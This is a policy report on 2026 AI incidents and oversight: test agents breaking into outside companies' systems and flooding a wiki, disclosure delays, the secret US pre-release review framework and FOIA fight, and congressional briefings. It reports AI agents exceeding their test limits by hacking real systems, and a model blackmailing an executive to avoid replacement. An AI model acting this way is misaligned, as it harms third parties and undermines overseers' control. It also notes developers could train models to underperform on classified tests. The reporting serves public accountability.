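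Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The comparison is shaky, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that it had no legitimate way to finish the task. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had also arranged for the developers' filters against hacking to be switched off. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider this setup as models improved, and that it had caught the agents through general network monitoring rather than by watching the test.

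Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents, in which their models entered real companies' systems. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and the Indian Express reported Google's that September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

### What brought the incidents to light

Hugging Face did more than any regulator to make the first case public. OpenAI might have traced the break-in without Hugging Face's help, since its own alert had already led staff to the stolen credentials. But by then Hugging Face had told the public and law enforcement, so OpenAI could not realistically have kept its role quiet. Still, victims can't be relied on to expose break-ins. The State of AI reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed theirs. If Anthropic hadn't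 searched its records, the public would probably never have heard about them.

Anthropic searched because OpenAI had publicly disclosed a problem. The disclosure gave other developers something specific to look for and made it easier for them to admit to a similar problem, since no company would be alone in having one. The timing suggests that Meta and Google acted for similar reasons, but doesn't prove it. On 4 August OpenAI said that its models, too, had reached the public internet during tests by Irregular.

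AISI, a government tester, disclosed how models built by two private companies had behaved. It was also admitting its own mistakes, but it had less to lose because it doesn't sell AI. Before publishing, it warned GitHub, the website where most of the actions took place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI has said it intends to have METR review the incident.

Outside investigators found most of the later OpenAI cases. They matched identical text and usernames across websites, and looked for answers to the same odd questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. This method works only when agents leave public traces. A web search could find thousands of posts on a wiki, but it could not find the break-ins by Anthropic's agents that the victims missed. "We have no idea how much is out there," Sydney Von Arx, whose group found the wiki, told Reuters.

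Legal pressure came later and has so far made less information public. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August. Fifteen states demanded that it preserve evidence, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Altman's meetings with members of Congress that summer also covered the breach.

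The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

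All the incidents in the table were public before the FTC confirmed its inquiry. The companies may have known about the inquiry earlier, so it could have encouraged some of September's disclosures. Its main value is probably that investigators with a subpoena can ask for internal messages showing when staff first learned of the wiki or the Australian intrusion, which outside researchers cannot determine from public web pages. As with discovery in Musk's lawsuit, lawyers see those messages first, and the public may see them only if the FTC brings a case or publishes its findings.

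### The companies' reasons for delay

On 25 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Altman responded the same day to complaints about the company's slowness. He wrote that OpenAI was balancing transparency against the need to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" and was dealing with the most severe cases first. He added that the agents had found flaws in other companies' systems, and that those companies should decide whether to disclose them.

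The volume of records is a fair explanation for events that OpenAI had not yet found. Anthropic searched quickly, but only for one kind of event in one kind of test, and it still missed one. The explanation doesn't work for the wiki incident if OpenAI already knew about it in June, because the company could have contacted the wiki's host without first searching petabytes of logs. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had still not contacted him, although the person who runs the site had spent hours cleaning it up.

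Protecting other companies is a good reason to withhold details, just as it was for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. OpenAI told the maker of the internal service about a flaw on 6 July, long before it discussed the service in public. Some victims may also prefer not to be named. The Record noted that OpenAI did not name any of the four additional services in its July update. But OpenAI could have announced in July, without naming a site or describing a flaw, that its agents had been posting on outside websites since May.

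Ranking incidents by severity can also obscure how many there were. In July OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or widespread as the Hugging Face break-in, and it gave Reuters a similar answer in September. Both statements may be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from either how many lesser incidents there had been, if any. The July update mentioned that agents had used "a few accounts" in other tests, but readers could not have inferred from this that the agents had posted on a wiki 18,000 times.

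OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as a research finding. In system cards, AI companies often describe unwanted behaviour as a general tendency of a model, without saying where it happened or whom it affected. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for reporting particular incidents and promised a framework within weeks. Critics pointed out that it had stayed silent while preparing to launch Astra. The timing looks bad but isn't evidence of motive, and OpenAI had already delayed Astra while it reviewed its safety practices after the break-in.

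The wiki incident can plausibly be treated as research, since the agents stole nothing from the site, which was almost dormant. TNW argues that even the European Union's reporting rules have no category that clearly covers it. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce wants AI developers to meet the standards that apply to other high-risk scientific research.

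## The unpublished US rules for reviewing new AI models

While OpenAI was working out how to report incidents like these, the US government was reviewing new models under rules that it would not publish. President Donald Trump ordered officials to write the rules on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They finished by the deadline of 1 August, explained the rules to selected companies on 4 August and had not released them four months later. Companies held most of the private knowledge in the earlier cases, but officials hold it here, so anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), although the government can refuse.

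### How the review is meant to work

Executive Order 14409, which created the review, is public. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a new model would go through these steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government secrets, works with other agencies to assess the model's hacking ability, using classified tests.
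2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

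The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners then have the model before the public does. GPT-5.6 came out before officials had finished the rules, but it too went first to officials, then to chosen customers, then to the public.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved had wanted a mandatory review. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, got the voluntary version and a shorter testing period. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models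 remains hidden*. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt forced to take part would have to sue under another law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the review could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if 30 days was too short. It also warned that model details held on government systems could attract hackers. The order's tests cover only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or to greatly speed up AI research, would not by itself qualify a model for review.

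### What leaked and what did not

The order left the practical details to a "voluntary framework", which the government has kept private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests but not the framework. Asked about this on 3 August, a White House official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

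*White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies joined the leading developers at the White House the next day. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

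People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers models that are closed-source (the developer does not let others download them), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models in high-security environments that log every user. Officials asked companies to send models nearly ready for release instead of early versions. They left out open models but told companies they might add them later, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

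According to leaked details reported by Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company that submitted a model would have to restrict its internal deployment for up to 30 days, which would disrupt any research that relied on the model. But the order also calls for protection against "insider risk" while the government has access, so the limit may instead apply to officials, or only to the copy they are testing.

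The leaks did not reveal what a model has to do to pass, what happens if officials still have concerns after 30 days, or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner.

CBS News noted in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's findings or even disclose that it took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman chose to mention it, calling the process "productive".

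### Reasons for secrecy

Mitchell's sources heard the secrecy defended on grounds of national security and because the document was still changing. A columnist for Semafor developed both defences. He argued that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities. The government would want to keep these private because it might use them in its own attacks. He also thought critics were wrong to suspect officials of hiding a rigorous test, because the science is so immature that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared AI with 1920s aeroplanes, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe.

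The first argument is a good reason to classify the tests, as the order already does. A list of the attacks that the NSA tries on each model would help other countries' hackers, and developers could train models to do badly on those attacks. The argument is a weaker reason to hide who conducts the review or how a company can contest the result. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Mitchell that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works", though he accepted that officials might need to classify the tests.

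The science is immature, which could justify a short delay, since a company might treat a rough draft as a fixed rule. But the immature science also means that officials have much to learn from outside researchers, who can't correct a procedure they haven't seen. Aviation became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes.

### Objections from left and right

Smaller companies objected that the largest developers had helped shape rules that everyone else might have to follow. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, signed a letter to Trump published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. They asked Trump to publish the framework's standards and procedures, but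 accepted that he might have good reason to withhold parts of it.

It is unclear whether the framework helps large companies overall. Leaving out open models spares their developers a possible delay of a month or more. But Nolan reported that some developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The effect depends on whether buyers treat the review as an endorsement, and no public evidence on that exists yet.

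Critics on both sides also called the review a licence in all but name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than President Biden's AI policy. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same charge, based mainly on events in June. Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that led the company to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and it waited for government approval before releasing the model to everyone.

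The directive to Anthropic relied on export-control law, not on the new order, so the review can be officially voluntary while companies still have reason to fear refusing it. The best test would be a company that declined a review, released a capable model anyway and suffered no consequences, but no such case is public. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It objects to one person holding that power without published rules or court review.

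The objection about accountability is the hardest to answer. In its *Complaint* (2026), the non-profit Protect Democracy argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that a company excluded from early access cannot know why. The Center for American Progress imagined officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out. Democratic senators have sent the administration several letters asking for answers. Gold reported on one from October about the industry's influence on the framework.

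### Public thresholds and classified tests

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, thinks the government can publish its rules for reviewing AI models and still protect its secrets (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, 2026). She accepts that officials should review powerful models before release, and uses export controls as an example of how to do it. For decades the US has published the technical limits above which a product may need an export licence. For encryption, these include key length, which determines how many guesses a codebreaker might need. A company can check its products against these limits while the government's methods of assessing products stay classified.

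The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training. An earlier federal rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. Developers can estimate the figure before they start, using a common approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text that the model learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, so the government would review it. With 16 trillion tokens, training takes 0.96 × 10²⁶ operations, and the government would not review the model, although it is probably about as dangerous. Developers can also make a model much more capable after its main training run with relatively little extra computing.

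De Mooy knows this, and would use a public threshold only to decide which models to examine. Classified tests would then measure the danger, and officials would update the threshold as the technology changed. She also wants officials to describe publicly, in general terms, the kinds of ability that trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will qualify for one.

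Her other proposals concern procedure. The review would have a time limit, and if officials had not acted by then, the developer could release the model. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to cite the law that allowed this and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. Each year, the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also tell the public promptly whenever it restricted a model.

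Allowing release by default is the riskiest of these proposals, because officials might discover a serious danger on the last day. But the June directive to Anthropic showed that officials can invoke an existing legal power very quickly. Publishing yearly figures would carry almost no security risk and would show whether the government ever rejects a model. But public reporting has been shrinking. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

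### The freedom-of-information case

FOIA gives anyone the right to request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless they fall under one of nine exemptions, and if only part of a document is exempt, it must release the rest where it reasonably can. A requester can sue over a refusal, and the agency must then justify it to a judge. The law does not cover the president's closest advisers, but it does cover several White House offices that helped write the framework.

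On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order created to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond, but Protect Democracy asked them to hurry. They must do so when the requester is an organisation that mainly distributes information and the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing.

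Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes the agencies' slow handling of the request. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy, replied that it had too few staff and would need more than 20 days. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did not acknowledge the request within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to speed it up. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House science office, asked for the request to be resubmitted by another route.

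Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. It argued that the information would soon lose its value, because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months and Congress was about to decide whether to renew a law that GOLD EAGLE relied on. It did not ask for the classified tests. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month.

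The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, almost all blanked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. But on 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

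With its refusal, the government sent a *Vaughn index*, named after the 1973 court case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. Such an index describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it, without revealing the contents, so that someone who hasn't seen the records can more easily challenge the decision. The fullest published account of this index is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, a small news site. The index lists 30 records, and the government withheld every page of them.

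| Records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Total: 30 records | 60 | | |

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. The government wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage". That is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, when he defended keeping "unclassified" things private. He may have used the word loosely, or officials may have classified the framework later. They can classify a document even after someone has requested it, but a senior official has to oversee the decision for each document.

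Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The government's own rules for reviewing models don't obviously fit that description.

Exemption 4 protects companies' confidential business information. The government said it took the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This is probably its best argument, because companies often have good commercial reasons to hide who their customers are. But the messages also record the government's official decisions about which customers to clear.

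Exemption 5 protects some internal government documents, including legal advice, discussions that lead up to a decision and communications with the president. It fits the draft order well because the draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers, but it fits the framework less well because officials had finished that document and gone through it with companies. The protection for presidential communications can cover finished documents, but not always. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had signed, partly because officials had circulated it widely within the government.

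Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, filed his own request for the framework and told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this were "textbook public records". He may be right that the framework is a public record, but he also said that the agencies could not claim executive privilege. That claim is too strong, because Exemption 5 can protect presidential communications in an agency's files.

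The index shows that the framework is only seven pages long, which fits the Semafor columnist's suspicion that there isn't much of a test to hide, although the classified benchmarks are separate. The first message clearing trusted partners is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and 36 days before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore choosing who could use new models before they had finished the rules for choosing them. The reference to customer lists suggests that developers propose the partners and the government approves them, which matches Altman's description of approval "customer by customer".

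When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government identified only the draft order in its index. The government may have no separate legal memo, or the memo may be in the files of the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue. The index also lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November. If the dispute continues, the judge can read the documents privately and order the government to release some or all of them. Unlike discovery in the Musk case, FOIA doesn't let the requester's lawyers read the documents privately, so Protect Democracy has to challenge the exemptions using descriptions a few lines long. Even so, Protect Democracy took only 12 weeks to obtain dates and a page count that reporters had not published.

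### The accord between Trump and AI companies

Trump took a more public approach on 29 September, when he signed an accord with Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia, and posted the text on social media that night. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether those controls worked, and a board committee at each company to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests he didn't think it was legally binding. The text left open turning the steps into law later. Some companies were already doing part of what they promised.

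The White House and the companies set deadlines on 3 December, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

| Promise | Deadline | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Little, unless the company names the auditor |
| Announce a process for controls that, among other things, stop models entering computer systems unexpectedly | 31 December 2026 | Whether it makes the announcement, and how detailed it is |
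| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company reports on the meeting |

The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting on time. They are also due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards, so an auditor may start work without definite standards to check against. By contrast, the auditor of a listed company's accounts has to publish an opinion on whether the accounts follow standards that the company didn't write. The steps that AP and Reuters describe don't require anyone to publish an AI auditor's findings.

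Public promises do have some force. Google, Meta and Nvidia have public shareholders, who could sue if their company falsely claimed to have kept its promises. Outsiders would also know that a signatory's controls had failed if another company reported a break-in by that signatory's agents. A lack of such reports would be much weaker evidence that the controls worked, because victims don't always notice a break-in.

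## What the US Congress says in public and hears in private

Congress could end the argument over the unpublished review rules by requiring the administration by law to publish them. Its committees can also subpoena documents and make executives testify under oath. But members rarely use these powers on a subject they aren't following, and at the start of 2026 few had said publicly that they took advanced AI seriously.

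### Counting members' statements

*What Washington Says About AGI*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in January 2026, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for public statements about AI by every member of Congress. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about AI as a risk to humanity, and how much they saw AI as a contest with China. The project cost about $300.

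Claude could not find substantial quotes from 151 members, or about 28% of the 535 voting seats. The post lists 21 members as "AGI-pilled", slang for taking AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats. Seven of them, including six of the Republicans, talked about AGI mainly as a race that China might win and said little or nothing about losing control of it. China also dominated what other members of both parties said about AI.

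A model may give the same member 90 out of 100 on one try and 30 on the next, so the researcher averaged the possible scores, weighted by how likely GPT-4o was to give each. If it had a 70% chance of answering 90 and a 30% chance of answering 30, the member would score 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72. Averaging makes the scores steadier but not more accurate, because the model may misread a quotation the same way every time. The researcher checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores. The figure of 151 may also be too high, because Claude may have missed things that members did say.

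The list of 21 doesn't include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a graduate degree in AI and chairs the House AI task force. Six months later he co-wrote one of the main bills on frontier models. The list therefore identifies members who talk about AGI, but they aren't necessarily the ones who understand AI best or will write the laws.

Public statements are also a poor guide to what members believe. Someone who works in politics commented under the post that a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Other members may have reasons to keep their concern private. Alex Bores championed AI regulation in New York's legislature. When he ran for Congress in 2026, Leading the Future, a political group funded by the AI industry, spent millions to defeat him, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have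 in Common*.

Sometimes members are less worried in private than their party sounds in public. In September 2026, while many Democrats were calling for urgent action, the senior Democrat on one committee told Axios anonymously that Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher whose warning had started the debate, was wrong. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, also reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, called for action within three days of that warning. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

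These figures aren't comparable with the January count, because a member can want AI regulated without expecting AGI. But concern had spread beyond the original 21. Senators Elizabeth Warren and John Kennedy, who made some of that autumn's starkest statements, were not among them.

### The June 2025 hearing

Some members had heard frank warnings well before then. On 25 June 2025 a House committee that studies competition with China held a public hearing on AI. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, asked whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead the technology. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and warned about a "rogue AI army". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told members that America was in two races, the familiar contest with China and a race towards superintelligence that he described as "humanity against time"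 (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an AI that acted independently of every country. Transformer wrote that such questions would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

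Jack Clark told a House subcommittee in 2018 to expect a "dramatic future". When he testified again, by then as Anthropic's head of policy, he gave a date, saying that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. He also described an experiment in which Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it, and said that other companies' models did similar things.

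Some people who worry about AI still accused Clark of holding back. He tended to follow an alarming point with a reassuring one, saying, for instance, that the blackmail came from an extreme test and that America could manage such risks at home. When a member asked about workers, he did not repeat Dario Amodei's forecast from four weeks earlier that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. When Johnson asked whether safety would slow the country down, Clark said that Anthropic had not seen a trade-off so far, and compared safety work to airbags, which had helped sell cars. That answer no longer held by September 2026, 15 months later, when Amodei published an essay asking companies to slow down.

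There is a good case for Clark's caution. He wanted the committee to support tighter controls on chip exports and more money for federal testing of models, but its members had come to talk about beating China. One of them asked whether his colleagues' links to the Biden administration were a conflict of interest. A witness who sounded extreme might have lost the votes he needed. The anonymous Democrat who dismissed Coxon in 2026 said that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility, which suggests that Clark's worry would have been realistic. Clark did plainly state the most important part of Anthropic's forecast, the date, but he was much vaguer about how dangerous Anthropic thought the technology would be when it arrived.

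Anyone could hear this forecast by watching the hearing or read it in the transcript. Yet half a year later, only about 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously, according to the LessWrong count. In this case, the gap came more from inattention than from secrecy.

### Closed forums and classified briefings

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" at which senators met technology executives and other guests without the press or the public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. They argue that this contributed to the failure of later bills, because the public heard too little to understand why they were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and Congress has also failed to act after many public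 hearings, so the closed forums may have made little difference.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, shows that closed meetings can still lead to a law. Negotiators for the European Parliament, the member governments and the European Commission settled the final text in private sessions known as trilogues. Unlike the Senate forums, the trilogues began after the Parliament had debated and voted on its own version in public, so outsiders could compare what it had asked for with the final text.

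Classified briefings are more restrictive than closed forums. *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (News, 2026) reports that the two companies briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions on 23 April 2026. These were among the first briefings the companies had given lawmakers about the hacking abilities of their new models. The committee oversees CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, yet the sessions came 16 days after the launch of Claude Mythos Preview and the Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs. By then, Anthropic's technical account of the model was already public.

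The same week, committee members watched a demonstration of how AI models with their safeguards disabled could help a person plan a school shooting or a bombing. Afterward, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said the models needed guardrails. A demonstration like this may persuade a politician faster than any report. There was also good reason to hold it in private, since a public version could have taught viewers how to use the models to plan an attack.

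Officials can also use a classified session to say very little. In September 2026 senators from both parties complained about a classified Pentagon briefing on defence strategy, which one Republican described as "dodge and punt". Another Republican said it had answered all his questions. The committee's chairman refused to discuss it, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. The briefing was not about AI, but a classified AI briefing would be just as secret, and voters would have no way to tell which senator was right.

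### September 2026

Congress returned from its summer recess on 14 September, days after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to PBS News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

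Schumer, by now the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all 100 senators on frontier model testing, China's access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, but he could not compel the administration to give one. President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race with China, and proposed that Congress meet with AI executives instead (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*).

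Sanders organised a private briefing of his own on 16 September. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks; Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the break-in. They had an hour, and nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

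Sanders invited both parties, but Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress had about a year to put safeguards in place. Warren said people were in the last few minutes of being able to meaningfully control AI agents. Kennedy thought even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity should be taken seriously, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution.

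Little of what the speakers believed stayed private, since Hinton repeated his warning publicly within hours of the briefing. Sanders had also spoken publicly the day before, at a conference run by Tegmark's institute, where he compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity (The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*). The members' questions and misunderstandings did stay private, and so did any changes of mind. If Sanders hoped that privacy would make it easier for Republicans to attend, it didn't work.

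Two weeks later Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, made similar arguments publicly before a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. In Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. He asked for far more transparency and complained that OpenAI had let outside researchers examine only one of several incidents.

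He also wanted the companies to use less of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of it for research, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. If those estimates are right, research would lose four-fifths of its computing power, and everything else, including customers and safety work, would have 80% more. Outsiders can only estimate the current share, and Congress could hardly enforce such a limit without first making the companies disclose how they use their computers, so his second proposal depends on his first.

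Chris Painter, who runs the testing organisation METR, said at the same hearing that companies and the government should tell the public more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Several senators agreed, but the hearing ended without a consensus on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

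On 5 October the New York City Council heard public testimony under oath from senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, something neither Sanders's briefing nor Schumer's demand could achieve. Three of the companies agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its speaker, Julie Menin. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) describes Menin's frustration with the witnesses' indirect answers. She concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

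| Format | Example from 2026 | What it makes possible | What voters miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | OpenAI and Anthropic with House staff, 23 April | Discussing secret intelligence and software flaws that nobody has fixed | Almost everything, because people who repeat secrets risk punishment |
| Private briefing | Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra, 16 September | Asking basic questions without looking foolish on television | Members' questions, and whatever the speakers don't repeat outside |
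| Public hearing | Kokotajlo and Painter, 30 September | Checking a witness's claims later | Secrets, and anything witnesses won't say on camera |
| Public hearing with a threat of subpoena | New York City Council, 5 October | Questioning companies that would rather not come | Answers that witnesses avoid giving |

Officials can answer Congress partly in public and partly in secret. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its restrictions on AI models in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). This approach would require officials to justify each thing they kept secret instead of closing the whole discussion.

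### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By the end of the month they had at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, however, and 76% of voters in the same poll opposed a new data centre in their community, so many of those who called the issue important may have been thinking more about electricity bills and land than about frontier models.

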